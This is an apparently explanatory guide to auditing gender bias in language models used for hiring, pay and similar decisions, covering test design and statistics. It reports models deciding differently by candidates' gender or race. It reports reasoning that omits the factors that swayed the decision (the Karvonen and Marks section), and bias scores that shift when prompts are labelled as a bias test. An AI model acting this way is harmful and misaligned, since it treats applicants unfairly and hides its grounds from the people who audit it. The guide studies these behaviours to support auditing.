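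The best design crosses every name with every profile, so that no name benefits from appearing on the better résumés. Forty names and 500 résumés make 20,000 requests, which is affordable for most models. If crossing is too expensive, the auditor can assign names at random from a large pool. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names for each combination of race and gender, and put no name on more than 12 résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran, who had only five names for each combination, repeated their analysis with one name left out at a time. This checks whether a gap depends on a single name, in which case it is probably not a gap between women and men.

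The auditor should also check that the model recognises the cue, by asking it in a separate request to infer the user's gender from the text. If a model recognises the gender of only 60% of the names and the rest don't affect its answers, a true gap of $2,000 will appear as $1,200. Tonneau and colleagues ran this check for race and found that GPT-5.2 identified more than 99% of Black users when the prompt stated their race, but only 9% to 36% when it gave a typical first name, depending on the list of names. Gender is probably easier to infer from a name than race is, but an auditor who finds no gap should confirm that the model recognised gender before concluding that none exists. Keita and colleagues also checked only race, though a cue like "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)" leaves little doubt about gender.

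### The version with no gender

Suppose a model suggests a salary of $84,000 for Thomas and $82,000 for Anna. The $2,000 gap doesn't show whether the model favours Thomas or penalises Anna. To find out, the auditor needs to test the same résumé with no indication of gender. If the model suggests $84,000 for that version, it penalises Anna, and if it suggests $82,000, it favours Thomas. This matters to an employer considering removing names from applications, because doing so would raise Anna's figure in the first case and lower Thomas's in the second. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each résumé, but all of them indicated a gender, so their results don't show which case applies.

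Deleting the name can change more than gender. Tonneau and colleagues found that adding a line with the user's name changed the answers in almost the same way whether the name was typically Black or typically White, which suggests that much of the effect came from having such a line at all. It is therefore better to keep the line and replace the name with initials or an applicant number. The model may also assume a gender when none is given. Two of the three models in that study assumed that nearly all users without a racial cue were White. If a model similarly assumes that an unnamed engineer is a man, the gender-free résumé will get the same salary as the man's, and any gap between that salary and the woman's will look like a penalty relative to a neutral baseline, even though the baseline is effectively male.

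An Italian study, *Beyond Names* (Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It asked eleven commercial models to suggest five suitable university degrees, using grammar to signal the student's gender. The student was *uno studente* and *indeciso* (undecided) in the male version, and *una studentessa* and *indecisa* in the female one. The study also tried two gender-free versions. One replaced the gendered endings with an asterisk or a schwa (ə), as some Italians do to include everyone, and the other did not mention the student.

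The study scored each list of degrees from 0 to 15 for its emphasis on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). A STEM degree earned five points in first place, four in second and so on down to one in fifth, so a list with STEM degrees only in first and last place scored 6. The distance between two groups was the average number of points the scores of one would have to move to match the distribution of the other. Masculine and feminine requests were 1.20 points apart, with less STEM for the feminine ones. When the requests also contained a typical male or female name, the distance was 1.73. The grammatical endings alone produced 69% of the distance on this measure, and between 61% and 76% across the study's three measures. An auditor who removes the names from Italian applications but leaves the endings may leave most of the gap in place.

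Most of the difference, however, comes from one form of the prompt. The distance was 2.62 points when the prompt began "You are a student", which casts the model as the student, compared with 0.50 when students asked for themselves and 0.57 when parents asked for a son or daughter. The effect on real students who ask for advice is therefore probably much smaller than the overall figure.

Overall, the feminine requests were 0.86 points from the version that did not mention a student, and the masculine ones were 0.36 points from it, as if the models treated women as the exception. But in the parents' requests this was reversed, with 0.61 for sons and 0.29 for daughters. The two gender-free versions also gave different results. When students asked for themselves, the mix of subjects in the version without a student was close to the masculine one, while the mix in the version with asterisks or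 schwas was close to the feminine one. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether women or men appear to get unusual recommendations. One possible reason is that the masculine is also the traditional Italian form for a person of unknown gender, while an asterisk or schwa is a clue to the writer's views. An auditor should try more than one gender-free version and be wary of any conclusion that depends on which one is used.

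### How much of a salary gap comes from the name

Keita and colleagues found a salary gap of 0.98% to 2.82% in favour of men, which came from several cues at once. Each of the 2,484 résumés had a male and a female version for each of six groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White). The name line gave a name, an honorific and pronouns. Other descriptors were an adjective, such as "decisive" for men or "empathetic" for women, a leadership role and a sentence about working with colleagues. A clause about memberships and languages indicated the ethnic group, but it was the same for both genders, so it could not cause a gender gap.

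The average gap ranged from $756 to $2,715 across the five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) and two roles. It favoured men in all six ethnic groups, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because every group had the same male and female descriptors. When the team told the models to use only the name, while still showing them the whole résumé, the gap grew in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. That instruction may have made the models rely on the name more than they otherwise would.

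The team swapped name lines and descriptors on 300 résumés, using only White and Black versions. They tested only four models because GPT-3.5 was no longer available. Since the experiment included every combination of name line and descriptors, their effects add up to the whole gap. The table shows how the estimate changed when the team replaced the female name line, the female descriptors or both with male versions.

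| Model and role | Male name line | Male descriptors | Both | Name line's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | 0.41% lower* | 1.03% higher | 0.62% higher | not detected |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | 1.47% higher | 1.03% higher | 2.50% higher | 59% |
| Llama, recruiter | 1.33% higher | 2.34% higher | 3.67% higher | 36% |
| Mistral, recruiter | 1.19% higher | 2.48% higher | 3.67% higher | 32% |
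| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | 0.19% lower* | 1.49% higher | 1.29% higher | not detected |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | 0.45% higher* | 1.51% higher | 1.96% higher | not detected |
| Llama, senior expert | 1.99% higher | 1.68% higher | 3.67% higher | 54% |
| Mistral, senior expert | 0.47% higher* | 2.85% higher | 3.32% higher | not detected |

\* Not statistically significant.

The name line had a detectable effect in four of the eight cases, where it accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap. These shares are rough because they are based on only 300 résumés, and the effects marked as not significant may still be real. The male descriptors raised the estimate in all eight cases, but they may have done so partly because the male roles included "senior manager" and "board committee chair", which would suggest a higher salary for anyone. When Keita and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both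 versions had the role "business leader", the gap still favoured men in all ten combinations of model and role and was significant in six. The other descriptors still differed within these pairs.

The models also recommended jobs and wrote short assessments. The first job they recommended was managerial slightly more often for men than for women, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. The assessments described women in warmer terms and men in more assertive ones, but when the descriptors were held fixed, changing the name line made a significant difference in only one of 16 comparisons. The models were mostly repeating the words in the résumé. An auditor who deliberately includes such descriptors should take them from real résumés, since a language model wrote the ones in this study and nobody checked how strongly human readers associate them with men or women.

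### Whether an effect of writing style is an effect of gender

The user's own writing can differ by gender too. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), Van Koevering and Field of Johns Hopkins University had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for help with e-mails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. The first used features that linguists have found more common among women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", and the second was more direct. Four models generally answered the first style in plainer and less formal language, most clearly for e-mails and job applications. A plain e-mail is often better than a pompous one, but plainer language could make an applicant seem less competent. When GPT-4 judged 103 pairs of its own job applications and resignation letters, it rated the writer of the document from the more formal style as more competent in 25 pairs, less competent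 in 11 and equally competent in 67.

 

The models may have matched the style of the request. Van Koevering told Human Resources Director, in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026), that this explained at most a third of the difference. But the study's figure is the share of the variation among replies that the complexity of the request explains, not the share of the gap. The direct requests were about 15 points more formal than the others on the study's scale, and the e-mails GPT-4 wrote in reply were about 3 points more formal. If each extra point in the request added a fifth of a point to the reply, matching would explain the whole gap, even if the replies also varied widely for other reasons.

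The rewriting also slightly changed the task in at least one prompt. A student's request for help with an e-mail to a professor became a question about how to write an e-mail to "our professor". Three readers rated the prompts for realism on a five-point scale. The direct versions averaged 4.33, about the same as real requests, while the versions with women's features averaged 3.35. Some of the effect may therefore be a response to odd, cluttered prompts that few women would write.

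Even if the effect of style is real, it need not involve any judgement about gender. Van Koevering and Field also asked the models to sign the documents with a typical man's or woman's name, which had virtually no effect. If the models had simplified their replies because "maybe" suggested that the user was a woman, a woman's name should have had a similar effect, unless the models largely ignored the signature. Dobson (2026), in *When 'I think' costs you*, concludes that the issue is the words people use and not only their gender. A man who hedges gets a plainer reply than a woman who writes directly.

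Women as a group can still be worse off if they hedge more often. Suppose hedging makes a reply 3 points less formal, and 30% of women's requests contain hedges but only 20% of men's. Replies to women would then average 0.3 points less formal than replies to men ((0.30 − 0.20) × 3), a tenth of the effect of hedging. Rewritten prompts show how a model responds to a style but not how often each gender uses it. To measure the actual gap, an auditor would need requests that women and men wrote themselves for the same purpose.

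## Asking the question: format, order, wording and context

An auditor with matched résumés and a suitable gender cue still has to decide what to ask. Nghiem and colleagues found that models preferred women as candidates but gave them lower salaries, and Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found a similar pattern. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, they gave seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the same 120 résumés under different names. They asked how qualified the candidate was on a scale from 1 to 10, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them. The models were 14% more likely overall to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and most rated women as better qualified, but five of the seven offered women less pay on average. They asked each question separately, so the lower offers cannot be a response to the higher hiring rate.

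### Which format suits which use

| Answer format | Real use it resembles | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Score or amount for one person | Screening against a cutoff, setting pay | Small gaps disappear in the rounding |
| Yes or no for one person | Interview invitations, loan approvals | A gap cannot show if nearly everyone gets the same answer |
| Choice between people | Filling one post from a shortlist | A slight preference can decide every close case; the order of the candidates matters |
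| Free text | Advice, references | Evasive answers can pass for fair ones |

An audit should use the same format as the tool it tests. A bank that approves every borrower above a certain score learns little from making a model choose between two borrowers.

A model might favour women by 0.05 points on a ten-point scale. If it scores equally good candidates separately in whole numbers, a man and a woman will usually get the same score, and the gap in average scores would be easy to miss. The same preference could make it choose the woman every time if it has to pick one of the two. Like the rankings in JobFair, such choices do not show how large the preference is.

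Allowing the model to declare a tie can also change the result. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine models compare résumés that hinted at the applicant's ethnic background with versions that did not. When the prompt forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly picked the résumé that came first, and in one comparison the other group was selected at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. The study concerned ethnicity, but forced choices could mislead an audit of gender in the same way. If the tool being tested must fill a single post, however, the auditor has to force a choice and deal with the effect of order separately.

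Format affects the stereotype tests too. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put 360 BBQ questions to three small models as multiple choice, as statements to agree or disagree with, and as open questions. In one item, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing it. Asked who is bad at maths, Llama 3.1 8B picked "the girl" from a list of answers, but wrote "neither of them" when there was no list. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text.

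The free-text scores were lower largely because the models gave definite answers less often. On the agreement scale, strong answers for and against the stereotype partly cancelled out, so an average near zero could hide a lot of stereotyping. These results show that format can change which model looks worst. A separate test is needed to show whether format can reverse a gap between men and women or only shrink it.

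### Choosing between a man and a woman

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026; preprint 2025) tested how 22 language models choose between two job candidates. Language models wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. Each of the 22 models then received a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and had to say who was better qualified. Rozado repeated each request with the names swapped, so that each CV appeared once under a man's name and once under a woman's. About 0.4% of the 30,800 requests produced no usable answer.

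The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases, and all 22 showed a statistically significant preference for women. Women were chosen more often in all 70 professions, though the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant. The preference tended to be stronger in professions where more women work. When the CVs also stated the candidate's gender, the share of cases in which the models chose the woman rose to 58.9%.

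Differences in CV quality cannot explain this result, because the model judged each pair of CVs twice, with the names swapped the second time. A model that ignored the names and always chose the better CV would pick the woman once and the man once. Since the model chose women 56.9% of the time, the share of pairs in which the woman won both times must exceed the share in which the man won both times by about 14 percentage points.

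When the models scored the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, the gap in favour of women shrank to only 0.09 standard deviations. Rozado adds that no single model had a significant gap in these scores. But the pooled gap across all 22 models is so far beyond chance (t = 16) that at least one model should have had a significant gap on its own, unless the separate tests used averages instead of individual CVs.

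Rozado's explanation is that a direct comparison reveals a bias that stays hidden when the model sees one CV at a time. The rounding of scores may also explain part of the contrast. Gaps don't always vanish when models score candidates separately, since Gerszberg and colleagues found higher ratings for women in that format. Rozado's candidates were also very similar in quality, so a slight preference can decide the outcome more often than it would in an ordinary pile of applications. This setup resembles the last round of hiring fairly well, when an employer chooses between a few strong finalists.

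### How a preference for the first candidate can look like a gender gap

In the same experiment, the models chose the first candidate in the prompt 63.5% of the time. That is 13.5 points from an even split, about twice the distance for gender. Of the 22 models, 21 significantly preferred the first candidate, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking preferred the second.

Suppose a model always picks the first candidate, regardless of gender. If an auditor gives it four pairs of equally good candidates and happens to put the man first in three of them, the model will pick the man in those three pairs and appear to favor men.

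| Pair | First order | Choice | Reverse order | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thomas, Anna | Thomas | Anna, Thomas | Anna |
| 2 | Greg, Emily | Greg | Emily, Greg | Emily |
| 3 | Ryan, Laura | Ryan | Laura, Ryan | Laura |
| 4 | Maria, David | Maria | David, Maria | David |

In the first order, men win three of the four choices, which looks like a gap favouring men. Over both orders, each gender wins four of eight. Researchers test both orders as a precaution, which they call counterbalancing.

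Labels need counterbalancing as well. In a further experiment, Rozado replaced every man's name with "Candidate A" and every woman's name with "Candidate B". The models picked Candidate A 52.3% of the time, which could be mistaken for a slight preference for men, although the models had no way of knowing the candidates' genders. When Rozado alternated the labels between the genders, the difference disappeared.

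In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), whether the man or the woman came first significantly affected the answers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the size of the effect depended strongly on the profession. Human participants showed no such effect. An auditor who reports results by profession therefore has to balance the order within each one. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tried all six possible orders of three candidates and found that the order markedly changed the choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten candidates have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so for longer lists it is easier to put the candidates in random order.

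Newer models may still have this problem. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose the better of two summaries, showing each pair in both orders. Depending on the model, they picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 24% to 53% of pairs. Not all of this reflects a preference for a position, since choosing at random would produce the same result in 50% of pairs.

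Counterbalancing removes the effect of order from the measured gap but not from the model. If the model always picks the first candidate, the audit will find no gender gap, even if the model would otherwise favour women. An applicant's chances will still depend on their place in the list. If the list follows the date of application and men tend to apply earlier, the tool will favour men in practice. An employer should therefore also test the tool with its candidates in the order it really uses.

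### When being chosen is bad for the person

Rozado's hiring experiment covered only a desirable outcome. A second study, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), published in January by the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, also covered undesirable ones. Twenty models chose between a man and a woman in 12 favourable scenarios, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and 12 unfavourable ones, such as a layoff, an eviction or a harsher sentence. As before, Rozado swapped the genders within each pair.

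The models chose the woman for 56.4% of the favourable outcomes, or 54.1% when only the name indicated gender. The preference appeared in most of these scenarios but was not significant in the two medical ones, organ transplant and treatment priority. For unfavourable outcomes, the models chose the man 51.3% of the time, which also slightly favours women. The only unfavourable scenario with a significant gap of its own was a quarrel between partners, in which the models blamed the man more often, as they did in the stories that Si and colleagues used.

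If the models only treated women better, and did so equally in every decision, they would have chosen men for about 56% of the layoffs and evictions. If they only named women more often, whatever the question, they would have chosen women for about 56% of them. The actual figures would fit a mixture of the two, with 3.9 percentage points from treating women better and 2.6 from naming them more often. Other explanations are possible, since a layoff differs from a promotion in more than whether people want it. Even so, an auditor who tests a hiring tool should not assume that the result also holds for choosing whom to dismiss.

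The models picked the candidate listed first for 57.2% of the favourable outcomes, but this preference was much weaker or absent for the unfavourable ones.

### What a few extra words can do

A prompt can also reveal what the auditor is looking for. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six models sentences such as "There is a person with long hair" and measured how likely each model was to refer to the person as "he", "she" or "they". They independently varied whether the prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. The sentence alone does neither. Putting "Complete the following description" before it adds an instruction, and extending that instruction with "while inferring the described person's gender" adds a mention of gender. A task that asked for the first word to come to mind allowed all four combinations, but not every task did.

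The shift between two versions of a prompt is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". If "he" falls from 60% to 30%, "they" rises from 10% to 40% and "she" stays at 30%, the shift is 0.3. The average shift was about 0.5 for most models. "They" became more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied between models. Mentioning gender generally changed the probabilities more than adding an instruction did.

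Some of this shift is unsurprising, because asking for a gendered pronoun is a different question from asking for any word. In Gao and Kreiss's printed multiple-choice examples, the version that mentions gender also has "They" as an option where the other has "She". These differences make it unclear how much of the shift comes from the model responding to signs of a bias test. Gao and Kreiss do not claim that the models know they are being tested.

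Their second experiment is more worrying for anyone who relies on published scores. They put "Gender Bias Test:" before each question in an existing benchmark about whether women or men prefer a certain subject. The measured bias fell for all four models on both parts of the benchmark they examined. For the largest model it fell from 0.80 to 0.19 on one part, and for one of the smaller models it reversed direction on both. A similar edit to another benchmark lowered all three of its bias measures for all four models tested. Auditors should therefore keep words like "bias" and "gender" out of test prompts unless the real prompt contains them.

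Testing a claim in only one direction can misstate the size of a bias. *BiasLab* (2026) presented ten models with the claim that men make better managers than women, and with the reverse claim. All ten favoured women overall, but they rejected the first claim more strongly than they endorsed the second. Using only the first claim would therefore have overestimated how strongly the models prefer female managers.

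### Adding a company and a shortage of places

Many audits give the model a résumé and little else. A real employer would also describe the company and the job, and could interview only some of the applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how such details affect models' answers. They gave models real résumés from information technology, varied the name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias.

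With this simple prompt, most gaps were small. Karvonen and Marks then added text from the careers page of Meta, General Motors or Palantir, and in some tests also told the model to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, and where the added context produced a clear bias, it favoured women over men and Black over White candidates. The bias remained after they deleted the passages on diversity from Meta's text.

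The 12-point figure is Mistral Small's racial gap, averaged over the four instructions. Gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks's published acceptance rates imply average gaps of up to about 8 points in favour of women. For GPT-4o, the rates imply the following gaps.

| Prompt | Men accepted | Women accepted | Gap favouring women | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, yes or no | 73.3% | 77.1% | 3.8 points | 0.21 |
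| Meta text, yes or no | 56.4% | 62.5% | 6.1 points | 0.26 |
| Meta text, reasons before the answer | 77.9% | 81.7% | 3.8 points | 0.24 |
| Meta text, reasons, top 10% only | 16.1% | 23.9% | 7.8 points | 0.49 |

Meta's text seems to increase GPT-4o's gap by more than half in percentage points, but it also made the model stricter, which can widen that gap even if the preference is unchanged. On the log-odds scale, which allows for this, the first three gaps are nearly equal, while the demand for the top 10% roughly doubles the gap. So scarcity seems to have mattered much more than the company for GPT-4o. That is not true of every model. With Meta's text, Mistral Small went from a gap of 0.3 points favouring men to one of 6.8 points favouring women, which a stricter standard alone cannot explain.

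Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the name and pronouns changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed that these changes had affected the decision. They also tried neutralising the patterns in a model's internal calculations that represent race and gender, which kept the average gaps below 2.5 points.

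### What to decide before the first request

When the prompt included Meta's text and the demand for the top 10%, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured women by 2 to 14 points, depending on which of four instructions against bias was added. If the employer will always use one prompt, the auditor should test that prompt, including the job advertisement and any limit on interviews. To support a claim about the model in general, the auditor should test many wordings, all written before anyone has seen the results. Agreement between the wordings strengthens the claim. Gao and Kreiss recommend reporting the range of results as well as the average.

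The best temperature for a test is the one the real tool uses. Temperature 0 makes answers easier to reproduce, but it can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. If a man has a 51% chance of a "yes" and a woman has 49%, then at temperature 0 he always gets a "yes" and she never does. If he has a 90% chance and she has 60%, both always get a "yes", and the 30-point gap disappears. Rozado's hiring study drew a random temperature between 0 and 1 for each pair of CVs and used it for both versions, so its results don't depend on a single setting.

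*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, asked each question once at temperature 0, while Merzlyakova and colleagues asked each one ten times at 0.7. Ten answers about one résumé are not ten independent observations, so it is usually better to use most of the queries on new résumés and repeat only a small sample.

*Refusals.* Gerszberg and colleagues repeated a request until they got a usable answer, while Rozado dropped the unusable ones. Both methods are harmless when refusals are rare, but they can create a gap when the model refuses more often for one gender. Suppose a model screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women and invites 450 of each, but gives no answer for 20 of the men and 100 of the women. If the auditor drops the cases with no answer, the invitation rate is 46% for men (450 of 980) and 50% for women (450 of 900), although the model invited equal numbers of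 each. The auditor should report refusals separately for each gender and decide in advance how to count them. If a refusal means the applicant hears nothing, it should count as a "no".

*A written plan.* The auditor should record these choices, with a date, before collecting any data. Take an invented audit of a tool that reads one résumé at a time and says whether to invite the applicant to an interview. Its plan might be:

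- 2,000 different résumés, each in a male and a female version, which makes 2,000 matched pairs.
- Ten wordings of the employer's prompt, each used for 200 of the pairs.
- The temperature of the real tool, and one answer per version.
- One further attempt after an unusable answer, and after that a "no".
- One main result, the difference between the invitation rates of men and women, along with the smallest difference that would matter to the employer.

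The auditor can still explore the data in other ways, as long as the report says which analyses were in the plan. It also helps to show how much the result depends on the analysis. Keita and colleagues calculated the salary gap in 48 ways, and it favoured men each time.

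## Testing whether the gap could be chance

Suppose the auditor carries out the plan for the hiring tool (the tool and all the numbers in this audit are invented). From the 2,000 matched pairs, the tool advances 1,040 women (52%) and 1,000 men (50%) to an interview, a gap of 2 percentage points favouring women. Because the tool's answers are partly random, the auditor has to estimate how often a gap this large would turn up if the tool treated women and men alike.

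| | Man advanced | Man rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman advanced | 940 | 100 | 1,040 |
| Woman rejected | 60 | 900 | 960 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

### Why only the discordant pairs count

The tool advanced both versions of 940 résumés and neither version of 900. These 1,840 pairs add equally to the women's and men's totals, so they don't affect the gap between them. The gap comes entirely from the 160 discordant pairs, of which 100 favour the woman and 60 the man. If gender made no difference, each discordant pair would be as likely to favour the woman as the man.

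McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no decisions, measures how far the split is from even. If b is the number of pairs in which only the man advances and c the number in which only the woman does, then

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 39² ÷ 160 = 9.5.

Subtracting 1 accounts for counts changing in whole steps. If the tool had no gap, about 0.2% of such audits would give a value of 9.5 or more, so the p-value is about 0.002, well below the conventional limit of 0.05.

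The auditor should also report a 95% confidence interval, which shows the range of true gaps that are reasonably compatible with the data. It depends on the standard error, the typical size of the error that chance causes in the estimate. With n pairs, this is

√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(160 − 0.8) ÷ 2,000 = 0.0063,

or 0.63 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 0.8 to 3.2 points, all favouring women.

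If the auditor treated the women and men as unrelated groups, the standard error would be 1.6 points and the interval would run from 1.1 points favouring men to 5.1 points favouring women, so the audit would miss the gap. Pairing helps because much of the variation in decisions comes from differences between résumés, which comparing within pairs removes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing for the same reason when two models answer the same questions. For salaries or scores, the auditor subtracts one version's figure from the other's for each résumé, then divides the average difference by its standard error.

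Gao and colleagues ran McNemar's test on 48,048 male-female pairs per model. GPT-5.4-mini decided differently for the man and the woman in 3,422 pairs, with 1,738 favouring men and 1,684 favouring women, and the gap was not significant. Google's Gemma 4 31B decided differently in 1,085 pairs, with 586 favouring women and 499 favouring men. That gap is only 0.18 percentage points, but the formula above gives a p-value of about 0.009.

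### What a p-value does not say

The calculation of a p-value assumes that there is no gap, so it cannot show how likely that assumption is. A p-value of 0.002 therefore does not mean that there is a 0.2% probability that the gap is due to chance. That probability depends partly on how common gaps are. If a regulator audits 1,000 tools, of which 100 have a gap, the test might detect 80 of these and, at the 5% limit, also flag 45 of the 900 tools without one. All 125 flagged tools have a p-value below 0.05, but 36% of them are false alarms.

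A p-value does not measure the size of a gap. The total number of pairs does not appear in McNemar's formula, so 160 discordant pairs that split 100 to 60 give the same p-value whether the auditor tested 200 pairs or 200,000. The gap is 20 points in the smaller audit and 0.02 points in the larger one.

A faulty design can also produce a low p-value. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring prompt to test whether the ratings would change. With one new wording, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale than those with White names (95% interval 0.22 to 0.42), a gap unlikely to be due to chance. However, the schedule for this test had paired the Black names with weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those paired with White names. When they compared the same applications under both wordings,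 the new wording changed the racial gap by only 0.01 points.

### When the pairs are not independent

McNemar's test treats every pair as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the auditor had only 100 résumés and used each one with 20 different pairs of names, again making 2,000 pairs, and the gap might again be 2 points. But a tool that prefers Anna to Thomas on one nurse's résumé will probably also prefer Maria to David on it, so the twentieth pair from that résumé adds little evidence to the first nineteen.

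How little depends on how strongly the within-pair differences for the same résumé correlate. With m pairs per résumé and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated gap (the square of its standard error) grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 20 pairs per résumé and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 2,000 pairs therefore contain about as much information as 417 pairs from different résumés. The standard error grows by a factor of √4.8, or about 2.2, from 0.63 to 1.38 points. The confidence interval runs from 0.7 points favouring men to 4.7 points favouring women, and the p-value is about 0.15, so the auditor can no longer rule out chance.

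Groups of related observations like these are called clusters, and their effect on the standard error varies widely. On three benchmarks with related questions, Miller found that the correct standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3 times as large as those calculated without accounting for clusters. Gao and colleagues had eight male-female pairs for each job advertisement. Accounting for this clustering raised the p-value for Gemma 4 31B from about 0.009 to 0.023, equivalent to a standard error only about 16% larger. The pairs Keita and colleagues used also form clusters, since each résumé produced six of them.

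An auditor can deal with clusters in several ways:

- *Clustered standard errors.* The auditor adds up the differences within each résumé and measures how much these totals vary from one résumé to another. If all 20 pairs from a résumé behave identically, they count as one observation.
- *Bootstrapping by résumé.* A computer draws 100 résumés at random from the 100 available, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all 20 pairs from every résumé it draws and calculates the gap. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these gaps form the interval. Gao and colleagues did this with job advertisements, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does it with questions, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together.
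- *Mixed-effects models.* These are regressions that estimate how much the answers vary between résumés, names and models, all at once. They are useful when every name appears on every résumé, because the pairs then share names as well as résumés.

A simple mixed-effects model assumes the same degree of similarity within every cluster. Clustered standard errors do not need this assumption, so *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing the two methods as a check.

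The auditor's regression must also allow the size of the gap to vary. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the study set in Japan, showed 60 résumés to five models under 12 male and 12 female names. Its mixed-effects regression gave a gap of 0.16 points on a ten-point scale favouring women, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.20. The regression allowed the average score to differ between résumés, name pairs and models, but not the gap. Pairing already removes most differences in average score, so the variation that matters here is in the gap. The gap did vary between models, since it was clear for GPT-4o but not significant for Llama 3.3 70B. The interval is therefore probably too narrow for a claim about models in general.

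### Why repeating one prompt says little about others

Sending the same request again reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Even unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

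The same problem arises with the wording of the prompt. Suppose the gap varies between equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. If an auditor tests only one wording, their estimate of the gap for such prompts in general will have a standard error of at least 2 points, even with a million résumés. Ten wordings reduce this part of the error to about 0.6 points (2 ÷ √10), so the plan for the worked audit includes ten. This source of error disappears if the employer will only ever use one wording.

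Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much error the usual calculations miss by ignoring choices such as the prompt wording and the model that judges the answers. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. More data made the problem worse, because the confidence intervals narrowed without moving closer to the true value.

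In Messing's safety test, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, compared with 44% for the choice of judging model. But wording can matter a lot for gender gaps, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash in Karvonen and Marks's study. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out which choices matter before spending the budget on more test items or repetitions.

### Correcting for many tests

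If an auditor tests 20 tools that have no gap, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will show a significant gap. Large audits involve far more tests. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases while varying 65 details, such as the defendant's sex or whether the trial was public. One test per detail and model makes 1,040 tests, of which about 52 would be significant by chance.

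The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the auditor reports. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets the limit for each at its rank times 0.05, divided by the number of tests. The auditor finds the last p-value in this order that is within its limit, then reports that gap and all those ranked before it.

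Suppose an auditor tests five invented tools:

| Tool | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, the gaps for tools A to D are significant. Only A's gap remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, while the gaps for A, B and C remain significant after Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 5, the next with 0.05 ÷ 4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. With this method, the gaps for A and B remain significant. It gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and never finds fewer gaps, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except that it is easier to explain.

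The choice of correction depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. An auditor who intends to accuse a company publicly should use Holm or Bonferroni. One who is screening for tools to examine more closely can accept a few false leads and use Benjamini-Hochberg. Either way, the correction must include every test the auditor ran. The software library *evalci* (2026) therefore corrects across all comparisons between models, so that a user cannot run many and correct only for those they choose to report.

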